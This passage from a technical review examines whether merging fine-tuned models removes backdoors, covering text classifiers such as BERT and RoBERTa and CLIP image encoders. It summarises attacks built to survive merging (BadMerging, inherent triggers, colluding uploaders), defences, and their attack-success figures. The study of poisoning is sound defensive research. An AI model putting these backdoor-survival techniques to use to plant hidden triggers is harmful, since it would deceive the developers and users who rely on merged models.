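θ = θ_base + λ(t + b)

With λ = ½, the task and the backdoor both fall to half strength. In the invented example, the margin becomes λ(10 − 4) = 6λ, which is positive for every λ above zero, so the backdoor overrides the task until both are gone. Averaging with a sibling also halves the 10, but the sibling contributes its own share of the 4.

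The example assumes that the base model adds no clean evidence. This is roughly true for a BERT classifier, whose final layer starts from random values at fine-tuning. CLIP can already classify pictures before fine-tuning, so moving the fine-tuned weights back towards the original ones should harm the task less and weaken the backdoor more than in the example.

The same arithmetic fits the earlier explanation of why the IMDB sentiment model hardly helped. A sibling that has barely moved from the base model acts almost like it, so the margin after merging is 5 − 2 = +3 instead of 5 − 4 = +1.

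*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used the base model as a repair two years before Arora and colleagues proposed merging with siblings. For each weight, it randomly takes either the suspect model's value or the base model's. If it keeps a share ρ of the suspect's values, the result is on average θ_base + ρ(t + b), the same shrinkage as before. The trade-off is also the same, because taking more weights from the base model weakens the backdoor further but reduces accuracy more.

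In the second step, the defender restores the task by fine-tuning the mixed model on a small clean data set, which had 64 examples in the sentiment tests. Clean examples rebuild the task without reinforcing the backdoor, as siblings do in weight averaging. But a rare trigger word seldom appears in them, so this training barely changes the word's input vector. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reset the 200 input vectors that had changed most relative to their words' frequency in ordinary text.

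Across seven attacks on SST-2, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 16.6% and accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning the suspect on clean data without mixing left the ASR at 100% for all seven. Fine-tuning the base model on the 64 examples alone gave only 76.1% accuracy, so the mixed model had kept much of the suspect's ability on the task. The method was not always reliable. On IMDB reviews, one rare-word backdoor still worked on 66.2% of inputs.

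A variant that kept the suspect's most heavily changed weights instead of a random selection removed less of the backdoor. Its average ASR was 25.4% on SST-2, and it also did worse on the IMDB and Amazon reviews. This suggests that backdoors may be concentrated in the large changes. If so, that could be another reason TIES, which discards the smallest changes, did worse than the plain mean when there were few parents.

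### Repair along a path between models

An earlier repair combined two complete models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, started with pairs of image classifiers trained on the same poisoned data, so both had the same backdoor. Their method relies on mode connectivity, the finding that a curve can often join two separately trained networks without the loss becoming high anywhere along it. The curve was

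φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) w_c + t² w₂

The curve starts at the first model's weights, w₁, and ends at the second's, w₂. Training on a small set of clean images sets the bend, w_c, so that models all along the curve classify those images well.

On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had an ASR of 1.1%, compared with nearly 100% for the two original models. Its accuracy was 88%, slightly above theirs. At t = 0.1 the formula gives 81% of the weight to the first model, 18% to the bend and 1% to the second model, so 82% of the mixture comes from backdoored models. Dilution therefore cannot explain the drop in ASR, most of which must be due to the clean training that produced the bend.

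Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor about as well, with an ASR of 1.5%, but accuracy was lower, at 84%. The path had a clearer advantage on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but the ASR was 4.3% for a model on the path and 63% after fine-tuning.

When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, accuracy collapsed to between 21% and 24%, while the ASR stayed between 91% and 97%. Disturbing the weights at random can therefore destroy the task before the backdoor, so a backdoor is not simply more fragile than the task. Averaging a suspect model with its siblings weakens the backdoor more than the task because it moves the weights in a particular direction, away from what only the suspect has learned and towards what all the averaged models have in common.

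### Limits of the linear account

Weight averaging takes the midpoint of a straight line between two models, so the loss has to stay low on the line itself. A low-loss curve somewhere else is not enough. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two parents' losses:

barrier = max over α of loss[(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂] − max[loss(θ₁), loss(θ₂)], with α between 0 and 1

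Two models have linear mode connectivity when the loss barrier between them is close to zero, as it usually is for siblings. Some high barriers come from mismatched activation statistics in the averaged network, and rescaling its activations can lower these barriers.

A low barrier protects the task but does not guarantee a repair, because the loss in the definition measures errors on ordinary inputs. A good repair also needs the loss on triggered inputs, with the attacker's label counted as the right answer, to be high at the midpoint. If both parents have the same backdoor, both losses can be low all the way along the line, and averaging then preserves the backdoor along with the task. The bound given earlier on the damage from averaging also caps the harm to the task without setting a minimum for the harm to the backdoor.

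The decomposition into base, task and backdoor also assumes that the effects of the three parts add together. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only where models are linearly connected, a condition they attribute to large models and extensive pretraining. They tested image classifiers, so their scaling curve may differ for a language model.

Simple dilution fails to predict one of the results on text. Under simple dilution, merging two models halves the strength of the suspect's backdoor, whatever the other model is. But in tests by Li and colleagues, the rare-word trigger worked more often after a merge with another backdoored model than after a merge with a clean one. The other backdoor had a different trigger but the same target label, so it may have made the merged model more likely to choose that label, which would reduce the clean evidence against it. In the invented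 example, the margin for two models would then be 5 − 3 = +2 instead of +1.

None of these papers proves how many siblings a repair requires. Li and colleagues prove a theorem for two parents in a linear network. It compares how far averaging and swapping layers each move the outputs from those of the parents, but it does not relate that distance to ASR. In the invented example, n must be greater than the trigger's contribution divided by the clean evidence for the repair to work. An owner could estimate the clean evidence from ordinary inputs, but measuring the trigger's contribution requires the trigger, which the owner does not have.

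## What if the merged models carry the same backdoor?

Averaging keeps what the parent models have in common. If enough of them map the same trigger to the same target label, the merged model will have the backdoor too. The outcome then depends on the share of parents with the backdoor, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure.

Studies of merging often assume that the merged models do not share a backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies exactly one parent and honest providers supply the rest. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a study of defences for merged image models, assumes that the attacker controls a single task. Neither assumption is safe for someone who collects checkpoints from a public hub.

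### Four routes to a shared backdoor

If the base model is poisoned, every checkpoint fine-tuned from it starts with the backdoor, and all the models in a merge may still have it. Choosing different checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base doesn't help, because they started with the backdoor too.

Several people may also train on the same poisoned public data set without coordinating or intending harm. Each of their models learns the same trigger and target, but in a separate training run, so the weights that carry the backdoor will differ somewhat. In the experiments on film reviews, siblings trained on the suspect's own data set gave the most effective repair, but they are also the most likely to have learned from the same poisoned examples.

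A third possibility is that the siblings are copies or descendants of one checkpoint. Anyone can download a model, train it a little further and upload it under a new name. Such models have identical or nearly identical backdoor vectors. Checking whether the files are identical finds only exact copies, because even a few more training steps change the file.

Finally, attackers can collude, or one attacker can upload under several names. They can then choose how many backdoored siblings to publish. They can also train each one separately so that comparing the files does not expose them, and for a small classifier the extra training takes little compute.

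### How large a share survives averaging?

In the invented example used earlier to explain dilution, the trigger added 10 to a backdoored classifier's margin in favour of the target label, and the clean evidence subtracted 4. If k of n parents have that same backdoor, the average has

margin = 10k/n − 4

This is positive when k/n exceeds 0.4, so the backdoor works on a typical input once more than 40% of the parents carry it. With the same spread in the clean evidence as before, the attack success rates (ASR) would be, in per cent:

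| Parents in the merge | 1 has the backdoor | 2 have it | 3 have it | 4 have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 4 | 7 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 25 | 84 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 50 |

Two backdoored parents in six are exactly as bad as one in three. The 40% threshold applies only to this example. In general, the threshold is the clean evidence divided by the trigger's contribution, so a backdoor twice as strong would need to be in just over a fifth of the parents. A merged model can therefore keep the backdoor even when most of its parents are clean.

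*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* tested averaging with one backdoored parent, whose attacker expected a merge. The attack success rate was 87.5% when that parent made up a third of the merge, 16.67% at a quarter, 4.17% at a fifth and zero at a sixth. These rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a small test set, but the drop between a third and a quarter is too large to be noise. The paper did not test a merge in which two parents carry the same backdoor. If only the share matters, it would take eight parents instead of four to get such a merge down to 16.67%.

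Collecting more siblings helps only if the backdoor is rare enough among the available checkpoints, because the share of backdoored models in the merge approaches their share in that pool as siblings are added. Suppose the owner merges the suspect with siblings picked at random, and a fifth of the available checkpoints share its backdoor. In this invented example, the chance that more than 40% of the parents carry the backdoor is 36% with two siblings, 26% with five and 12% with ten. If half the checkpoints share the backdoor, the chance rises from 75% with two siblings to 81% with five and 83% with ten.

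### Swapping modules instead of averaging them

Li and colleagues propose module switching as an alternative to averaging, partly because averaging fails when some of the parents share a backdoor. The merged model takes each module whole from one parent or another. A module here is one of the six large weight matrices in each layer of a transformer. Four belong to the attention block, which lets the words of a text influence one another, and two belong to the feed-forward network that follows. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, and therefore 144 modules.

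The reasoning is that a backdoor is a shortcut through several modules, and it seldom forms in the same modules in different models. Averaging weakens the whole shortcut but leaves it in place. Swapping modules between models can break it, because the module that recognises the trigger in one parent may then feed into a module from another parent that was never trained to react to its output.

With two parents, 144 modules allow about 2 × 10⁴³ layouts. Li and colleagues score each layout without testing it on data. The score falls when connected modules come from the same parent, whether the connection is within a layer, between neighbouring layers, or along the residual path, which also carries a layer's output directly to later layers. The penalty for residual connections halves with each additional layer of distance. The score also falls if one parent supplies too many modules of a given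 type, and rises with the number of different layer patterns.

An evolutionary search then tries to find a layout with a high score. It starts with random layouts, then spends two million rounds making small changes to good ones and discarding the worst. This took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor for two parents and 4.3 hours for four. The search doesn't use the weights, so the owner can reuse its result for any models with the same structure. Li and colleagues applied the layout they had found for RoBERTa-large to BERT-large and DeBERTa-large without searching again.

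A layout for two parents also has a mirror image, in which the parents trade places. To choose between the two merged models, the owner needs 20 to 50 clean samples per class. The selection goes like this:

1. For every parent, and for their plain average, construct an artificial input that makes the model predict a given class. Do this for each class.
2. Compare the model's internal representation of that input with its representations of clean samples from the other classes. The class with the largest distance, summed over the models, is the suspected target.
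3. Run clean samples from the other classes through both candidates, and keep the candidate whose representations lie furthest from the average model's artificial one for the suspected class.

When Li and colleagues merged a suspect RoBERTa-large model with one clean sibling on SST-2, module switching cut the rare-word trigger's ASR to 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging. Switching had a smaller advantage against the synonym trigger (39.0% versus 43.3%) and was slightly worse against the sentence-structure trigger (25.5% versus 24.9%). On AG News, switching did much better against the inserted-sentence trigger (16.6% versus 56.6%) but worse against the sentence-structure trigger (48.0% versus 36.4%). The two methods performed about equally when merging three models that all had different backdoors.

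Much of the advantage comes from the final choice between candidates. Over six pairs of backdoored models on SST-2, the selected candidates had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 32.4%, compared with 41.9% for the rejected candidates and 40.2% for plain weight averaging. For the pair with rare-word and synonym triggers, the selected candidate had an ASR of 40.4% and its mirror image 72.4%, so an owner without clean samples to choose between them might well have done better to average the weights.

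The layout also affects the attack success rate (ASR). A layout from a search that stopped early left the rare-word trigger with an ASR of 39.4% in a merge with a clean sibling, no better than averaging. Full searches with three random seeds produced layouts that matched at only 10 of the 144 positions. For the pair with rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers, these layouts gave average ASRs of 22.0%, 23.5% and 30.0%, against 31.9% for averaging. Dropping the penalty on links between neighbouring layers raised the ASR by 10 to 25 points in three tests, which supports the idea of a shortcut running from layer to layer.

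### What the theorem about switching proves

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem in favour of switching, for the two-layer linear network described earlier. For two parents i and j and an input x, let

u = W₂(ΔW₁ⁱ − ΔW₁ʲ)x and v = (ΔW₂ⁱ − ΔW₂ʲ)W₁x

Here u is the difference in output that comes from the parents' first layers, and v the difference that comes from their second layers. The averaged model lies halfway between the parents, at a distance of ½‖u + v‖ from each, which makes ‖u + v‖ in total. A model with one layer from each parent differs from one parent by v and from the other by u, for a total of ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. The theorem states that

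‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖

This is the triangle inequality, and it is correct, but it concerns the distance between the merged model's outputs and those of its parents. It does not bound the attack success rate (ASR), because an output can change a lot while the attacker's label still scores highest.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one candidate over the other, although Li and colleagues use it to motivate their selection step. Both switched models have the same total distance, ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, but one can have nearly twice the ASR of the other.

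A more informative identity in the same paper is that, in the linear network, the backdoor terms of the two switched models have the same sum as those of the two parents. Their mean is therefore the backdoor term of the averaged model. Suppose a backdoored parent's first layer adds 6 to the margin and its second layer adds 4, while the other parent is clean. The backdoor term is then 5 in the averaged model and 6 and 4 in the switched models. Subtracting clean evidence of 4 leaves margins of +1 for the averaged model and +2 and 0 for the switched models. One switched model can do better than the average only if the other does worse, which is roughly the pattern in the measurements on SST-2.

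Any real advantage of switching over averaging would have to come from layers that work only in combination. The product ΔW₂ΔW₁, which Li and colleagues leave out, represents that combined effect. If one parent is unchanged from the base model, averaging keeps a quarter of this product and switching keeps none of it. The omitted term therefore describes how switching cuts the shortcut better than anything in the theorem does.

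The theorem gives no guarantee when the parents are identical. In that case u and v are both zero, and averaging and switching both return the parent model with its backdoor intact.

### Tests with repeated backdoors

The most direct test of a shared backdoor by Li and colleagues merged four RoBERTa-large models on SST-2, in two pairs. Both models in a pair had the same backdoor, so each backdoor was present in half the parents. These were the results, in per cent:

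| Two models with each of these triggers | ASR after averaging | ASR after switching | Clean accuracy, averaging / switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words; inserted sentence | 56.3; 7.4 | 32.0; 9.1 | 96.3 / 96.7 |
| Rare words; synonyms | 74.0; 50.3 | 51.1; 60.3 | 96.1 / 95.7 |
| Rare words; sentence structure | 63.9; 29.0 | 42.4; 24.2 | 96.2 / 96.2 |

Averaging four models did no better than averaging two when the added models carried the same backdoors. With two such models added to the rare-word and inserted-sentence pair, the rare-word trigger's success rate was still 56.3%. Adding one model with a different backdoor to that pair had brought the rate below 10%.

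All six rates after averaging match those of the corresponding two-model merges to the decimal, which is closer than the k-of-n rule alone would suggest. Separately trained models would be unlikely to match so exactly. Each pair was probably two copies of one checkpoint, because (A + A + B + B)/4 is the same model as (A + B)/2. If so, this half of the experiment confirms only that arithmetic, and it represents duplicated checkpoints better than poisoned data sets or careful colluders.

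Switching lowered the average ASR of the two triggers by between 6 and 13 points. The benefit was greater for the rare-word trigger, while the synonym backdoor became stronger, with its ASR rising from 50.3% to 60.3%. None of the merged models was close to clean. For rare words and synonyms, the average ASR was 40.4% with the two-parent layout and 55.7% with the four-parent layout. If the pairs were copies, the four-parent layouts mix the same two models in new ways, and that gap would reflect the choice of layout.

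A second experiment merged two models that had the same rare-word trigger but opposite target labels. Averaging left one backdoor with an ASR of 78.0% and the other with 2.4%. Switching gave 38.7% and 16.0%. The parents do not share a backdoor in the sense used here, because the trigger produces opposite labels, although Li and colleagues call the attacks identical. Two equally strong backdoors should cancel in the average, so the uneven result suggests that one was much stronger.

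They also tested different triggers with different target labels. On SST-2 they merged a model whose rare-word trigger produced "negative" with one whose inserted sentence produced "positive". The two triggers' attack success rates were 47.2% and 71.2% after averaging, and 20.0% and 65.9% after switching. When both triggers targeted "negative", the inserted sentence's rate was only 7.4% after averaging. Different targets therefore don't always make the repair easier, even though the labels compete. With two image triggers on CIFAR-10, the rates were 0.3% and 18.8% after averaging and 0.4% and 19.1% after switching, so switching was no better there.

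Switching was more useful for the patch and physical-object triggers on CIFAR-10, the pair that may have shared a backdoor by accident. It left the attack success rate at about 18.5% for both, compared with almost 40% for averaging. The same two triggers were also the hardest pair on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Averaging left their success rates at 58.5% and 35.9%, and switching left them at 48.2% and 29.1% but lowered accuracy by nearly four points.

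### When separately trained models learn the same trigger

None of these experiments clearly includes parent models that learned the same trigger and target in separate training runs, which is the case a poisoned data set would produce. Such parents may still differ enough for merging to remove the backdoor, because two networks can detect the same word in different layers and pass the signal on by different routes.

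Whether different routes help weaken the backdoor depends on how its parts combine. If their effects simply add, k backdoored parents out of n contribute 10k/n to the margin, whether they use different routes or are copies. Different routes help when the backdoor needs two changes that multiply each other. Suppose two of four parents are backdoored. If the two are copies, both changes survive at half strength and their product at a quarter. If they use separate routes, each route has both changes at a quarter strength and a product of one sixteenth, so the two routes together give an eighth. Real backdoors probably lie somewhere in between. In the pairs of attention matrices that Li and colleagues measured, the product term was small, which suggests that the effects mostly add and that different routes would help the owner less.

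Measurements of how similar such backdoors are can be hard to interpret. Pawlak and colleagues compared backdoor vectors for an ordinary fixed image trigger and found cosine similarities of 0.39, 0.46 and 0.47 on three data sets. Whether these figures show partial overlap depends on how the vectors were made. To make several backdoor vectors, the researchers subtract different clean models from the same backdoored one. If all these models have equally long task vectors with equal pairwise similarities, any two of the resulting backdoor vectors have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, whatever the backdoor. If the comparison used that procedure, the figures are weak evidence about backdoors from separate training runs. If each vector instead came from a separate pair of backdoored and clean models, the expected similarity without any common backdoor would be about zero, and 0.4 would be substantial.

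Even real differences of that size would be weak protection. Task vectors of separately trained sibling models are not much more alike than that, and averaging still preserves the task. If every model learned the backdoor from the same data, the backdoor is part of the task they learned, so averaging should preserve it too.

In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Pawlak and colleagues added two backdoor vectors to a clean model, and the second raised the ASR of the first. The effect was strong when the attacks differed in random seed or in the patch's position on the image, and weaker when they differed in target class or task. So backdoors can reinforce each other without matching exactly. The triggers were probably patterns optimised against the base model, since a fixed pattern needs no seed. Trigger words in a text classifier may behave differently.

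A direct test would take little compute. It would involve fine-tuning several classifiers on the same poisoned data set with different seeds, averaging two, four and six of them, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) of each merge. Until someone publishes such results, it is prudent to assume that merging models trained on the same poisoned data removes the backdoor little better than merging copies of one model.

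### A poisoned ancestor

A backdoor in the base model is the extreme case, because k equals n. If b₀ is the backdoor in the base and fine-tuning leaves it alone, every parent is θ_base + b₀ + tᵢ, and the average is

θ_merged = θ_base + b₀ + (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

The margin stays at 10 − 4 = +6 however many siblings are merged. Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor slightly in each sibling, but the merge roughly averages what remains of it. Even an unpoisoned base model can have weaknesses that all its descendants inherit.

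One experiment by Arora and colleagues seems to address the case where the merged models carry the same backdoor. They poisoned BERT-base with Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews using RIPPLEs, Kurita and colleagues' method for planting a backdoor in pretrained weights. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean SST-2 data and merged them with their other backdoored SST-2 models. They report that merging neutralised the attack.

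Arora and colleagues, however, fine-tuned the other five parents from the ordinary BERT-base, so those backdoors came from the SST-2 training data rather than from poisoned weights. The description of the merge is ambiguous. If each of the three RIPPLEs models was merged separately with these five, one parent in six had a poisoned ancestor. If all three were merged with them at once, three in eight did. Both shares are below the 40% threshold in the invented example.

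The rare-word model among the five used a list of trigger words that Arora and colleagues took from Kurita and colleagues. If the RIPPLEs models used the same words with the same target, the backdoor was present in two of six parents or four of eight, and four of eight would be a hard test. But Kurita and colleagues' sentiment attack targeted "positive", while the rare-word model targeted "negative". If the RIPPLEs models used the same words but kept the original target, the rare-word parent mapped those triggers to the opposite label and so helped the repair. Arora and colleagues do not give the target label for this experiment, so it can't count as evidence about shared triggers either way.

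The experiment shows that averaging can dilute a backdoor planted before fine-tuning if most of the other parents descend from a clean version of the same base. The poisoned weights then act like any other backdoor vector, because the other parents lack them. This is useful to an owner who suspects that their model was built on a modified copy of a well-known model and can find others fine-tuned from the original.

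Merging doesn't help an owner whose sibling models all descend from the poisoned model. There seems to be no published experiment on such a merge. In principle, an owner who had both the poisoned base and the clean original could subtract the poisoned base from each sibling, which removes the inherited backdoor b₀, and add the mean of the resulting task vectors to the clean original. But the owner would need to know which ancestor was poisoned, and could then fine-tune the clean original again instead.

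## Can a backdoor be made to survive merging, and do other merging rules stop it?

An attacker who expects a model to be merged can build a backdoor that survives, and changing the merging rule doesn't reliably remove it. In tests on image classifiers, such backdoors kept success rates of up to nearly 100% in merges that almost erased an ordinary backdoor. Most of them exploit a weakness in the base model. Averaging preserves this weakness because all the models being merged share it.

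### Injected and inherent triggers

Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger injected if it is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that has no effect on the base model. An injected trigger works only through the weights the attacker planted. They call a trigger inherent if the attacker chose it to exploit a weakness of the base model. Such a trigger already pushes the base model towards the target label, and the planted weights add to that push.

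The invented example from earlier sections, with its margin of 10/n − 4 for a merge of n models, shows why this matters. Suppose now that 3 of the trigger's 10 points come from the base model and only 7 from planted weights. Averaging dilutes only the planted part:

margin = 3 + 7/n − 4

With the same spread in the clean evidence as before, the attack success rates (ASR) are, in per cent:

| Models averaged, one of them backdoored | Injected trigger | Inherent trigger |
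|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 99 |
| 3 | 25 | 91 |
| 6 | 1 | 57 |
| 10 | 0 | 38 |
| Clean models only | 0 | 16 |

The inherent trigger never falls below 16%, no matter how many siblings the owner adds. If the base model contributed more than 4, the trigger would work on a typical input even in a merge of clean models.

Pawlak and colleagues checked this by merging only clean models. Injected triggers had no effect, but inherent triggers still worked. The inherent triggers became weaker as more models for the same task were merged, but not when the models were for different tasks. Fine-tuning on a task probably corrects some of the base model's weakness on that task, and only models for the same task add that correction to the merge.

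### BadMerging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack designed for merging. The attacker publishes one model with good results on its task and hopes a developer will include it in a merge. The attacker doesn't know the other models, the merging rule or the weight each model will receive. All the other contributors are honest.

The main tests merged six CLIP image classifiers, each fine-tuned on a different task, under five merging rules. Four older attacks worked on 89% to 100% of triggered images before merging and on at most 28.3% afterwards. BadMerging still worked on 96.7% to nearly 100% under every rule, including TIES and a rule that learns a separate weight for every layer of every model. The merged model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack.

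The attacker could also target a task whose model came from an honest contributor. With a car model as the target, the ASR was between 89.2% and 99.8%, depending on the merging rule and the attacker's own task. A merged model can therefore misidentify cars even if the car model came from a trustworthy source.

Two further measurements show how much of this comes from the base model. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues used an inherent trigger without planting a backdoor, it worked on 11.5% to 52.3% of images after merging. It had worked on less than 6% in the contributor's fine-tuned model alone, so merging brought back a weakness that fine-tuning had mostly removed. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, a BadMerging trigger aimed at the car task worked on 79.3% of images in the honest contributor's car model before any merge. The clean-model rate is not a useful repair target for such a trigger,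 because a model with no planted weights is already unsafe.

### One backdoored encoder among clean ones

BadMerging's results come mostly from merges of models for different tasks, whereas a repair normally uses siblings that do the same task as the suspect. Pawlak and colleagues tested both kinds of merge. They also strengthened each attack to help it survive dilution. In the table below, each merge has one backdoored CLIP encoder and the rest are clean. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, first on CIFAR-100 and then on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

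| Attack | Ten models, same task | Six models, same task | Six models, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (injected trigger) | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 2.0 / 0.7 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 12.2 / 29.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| BadMerging (inherent trigger) | 27.3 / 84.0 | 34.9 / 97.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The ordinary BadNets backdoor almost disappears in every merge, in line with the earlier results on text. The BadMerging backdoor does not, although siblings weaken it on CIFAR-100. Its ASR there is 34.9% with five siblings and 99.9% with five models for other tasks. The CIFAR-100 figures vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 12 points in the ten-model merge.

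A backdoor can survive merging without an inherent trigger. The strengthened BadNets attack uses a fixed pattern, and it worked on every image in the merges of six models. Each model in those merges had a weight of 0.2, slightly more than the 1/6 it would have in a plain mean. In the merges of ten, the attack's ASR fell to 12.2% and 29.5%, as we would expect from diluting a backdoor that starts out much stronger. An owner can overcome an injected trigger by merging enough siblings, but can't know in advance how many are needed.

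The attack's success also depends on the model's architecture. All the results in the table are for ViT-B-32, a fairly small image encoder. In ten-model merges, ordinary BadMerging worked on only 0.1% and 0.3% of images with the larger ViT-L-14, and on 11.0% and 4.0% with ConvNeXt, a different type of encoder. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the attack fails on ViT-L-14 because this model reads an image in patches smaller than the trigger. The strengthened version of BadMerging still worked on 32.2% and 94.1% of images with ViT-L-14, and on nearly 100% with ConvNeXt.

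Replacing averaging with TIES did not stop BadMerging either. Its ASR in the ten-model merge rose to 58.2% on CIFAR-100 and fell to 67.4% on the ImageNet subset, while the strengthened version stayed above 99.9% on both. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports that BadMerging's ASR in six-task merges was 96.4% with simple averaging, 99.7% with TIES and 99.8% with DELLA, a rule that drops small changes at random more often than large ones. These rules all combine the parents' changes and add them to the same base model, so none removes a weakness in that base.

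### Defences that remove planted weights

Several defences try to find and remove the harmful part of the weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, use two masks to mark parameters to reset to their base-model values. The first covers parameters where the tasks interfere with each other. The second covers the parameters that react most to a stand-in for the unknown trigger, which is a small change to the images that the defender computes to mislead the merged model. The method needs unlabelled images from every task and assumes that the stand-in affects the model much as the real trigger does.

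Their main test merged six CLIP classifiers, two of them with backdoors. On the two backdoored tasks, the average ASR was 93.1% with plain averaging, 70.8% with the most accurate existing merging rule and 64.5% with the masks. Over all six tasks, the masks were nearly as accurate as that rule (85.2% against 85.9%), while plain averaging reached 71.5%. The masks were much more effective on one backdoored task than the other. They reduced the ASR on aerial photographs (RESISC45) to 43.4%, close to the clean-model rate of 42.1%, but on satellite images (EuroSAT) it remained at 85.6%, against 24.4% for a clean model. With four backdoored models in the merge, the EuroSAT ASR was still 82.6%.

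Adding a clean sibling model for each of the two backdoored tasks lowered the ASR more than the masks did. With the masks, Yang and colleagues measured an average ASR over the six tasks of 35.8% without the siblings and 24.5% with them, the latter being about the average for clean models. Averaging with the same siblings left 29.5%.

Resetting parameters to their base values should not remove a weakness in the base model. Yet when Yang and colleagues added BadMerging to the merge with two backdoors, the average attack success rate rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%. The masks may have stopped BadMerging by removing its planted weights, without which an inherent trigger is much less effective. But this was one test on one architecture, and the masks had left a conventional backdoor nearly intact on EuroSAT.

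Pawlak and colleagues instead propose subtracting a backdoor vector from the merged weights. The defender doesn't know the attacker's vector, so they make their own by training a model with a simple trigger, such as a white square, on any data set. The method assumes that different backdoors share some structure, and it doesn't require the attacker's trigger or data.

Subtraction only partly worked. On the ImageNet subset, it lowered BadMerging's ASR in the ten-model merge from 84.0% to between 65.3% and 66.8%, depending on the defender's trigger, and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Subtracting more lowered the ASR to 50.7% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. Against the strengthened attack, this larger subtraction lowered the ASR only from 99.99% to 99.1%. It worked better on ViT-L-14, where it lowered the strengthened attack's ASR from 94.1% to 56.8%.

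Geometry suggests why the effect is limited. If the defender's vector has a cosine similarity of c to the attacker's, subtracting the best possible multiple of it leaves

√(1 − c²)

of the attacker's vector. Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on the ImageNet subset between the two types of backdoor vector. At least 86% and 75% of the length would then remain. The real overlap could be smaller still, because part of the measured similarity may come from subtracting the same clean model to make both vectors.

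*From Parameters to Feature Space* independently tested subtraction on a merge of six tasks. Subtraction reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 64.2%, but it also reduced accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. The defender subtracted the vector at several times the strength that Pawlak and colleagues used, which probably explains most of the lost accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline rather than a final solution.

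An owner with no sibling models could use the method from *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which needs only a single model and no real data. The owner first runs an unlearning procedure on random inputs and records how much each neuron's weights change. Lin and colleagues found that these changes correlate with those from unlearning poisoned examples, so they indicate which neurons may carry the backdoor. Pruning those neurons removes the backdoor but lowers accuracy, so the owner then merges the pruned copy with the original to recover it.

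The merge uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. It uses the weight changes from the first step to determine how much of each neuron in the pruned copy to combine with each neuron in the original. An ablation in the 2024 preprint of *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* compared this with fusing the two models position by position, which preserved accuracy but failed to remove the backdoor. That fits the dilution account, because fusing with the pruned copy, like merging with a single clean sibling, leaves the planted weights at a substantial fraction of their strength.

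Lin and colleagues report that, on three benchmark data sets, the full method kept accuracy high and defeated all seven attacks they tried. The method targets neurons that carry a planted backdoor, so these results are only weak evidence that it would stop triggers that exploit the base model.

### Training against the weakness

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), the method in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, trains an additional model to resist triggers and merges it with the suspect merge. With τ_merged for the combined task vector of the existing merge and τ_anti for that of the additional model, the result is

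θ = θ_base + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti

where α is between 0 and 1. The experiments against BadMerging used α = 0.5, which halves everything that the original merge had added to the base, including any backdoor.

Training the additional model takes two stages:

1. The defender splits the merged model's internal features into directions that carry the correct label and directions that don't. They then learn a disturbance that strongly affects the latter while leaving the content of the image recognisable. This disturbance replaces the unknown trigger.
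2. The defender trains the additional model so that a mixture of its features and the merged model's gives the correct label despite the disturbance. At each step, the training looks for the nearby version of the disturbance that does the most harm.

The second stage mixes features, but the final step mixes weights. This works only if averaging the weights of two models gives roughly the average of their features, a property that *From Parameters to Feature Space* calls cross-task linearity. For weights at a distance ‖δ‖ from each other, the error is at most

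α(1 − α) λ_max ‖δ‖² / 2

where λ_max caps the curvature. At α = 0.5 this is λ_max‖δ‖²/8, the same form as the earlier bound on the damage from averaging.

Against BadMerging in the six-task merge, LFPM lowered the ASR from 98.4% to 0.5%. That is far below the 79.3% measured on the clean car model, so the training must have corrected the base model's weakness as well as diluting the planted weights. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to evade it reached 2.4%, compared with at least 18.1% against the four other defences in the test. When two contributors had each planted a different backdoor, LFPM lowered the two ASRs from 89.5% and 94.3% to 0.7% and 9.8%.

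The repair lowered average accuracy from 63.6% to 58.7%. The loss was less than half a point for everyday objects, scenes and pets, but 9.8 points for traffic signs and 16.5 for satellite images. The additional model learned from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, few of which resemble satellite images, so it could not restore the accuracy that task lost when the original task vector was halved. Training on images closer to the tasks might reduce this loss, but the defender would have to collect them.

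Unlike the repair that started this line of research, the method also requires thousands of labelled images and two rounds of training. The published tests cover only CLIP image classifiers.

### Tests on language models

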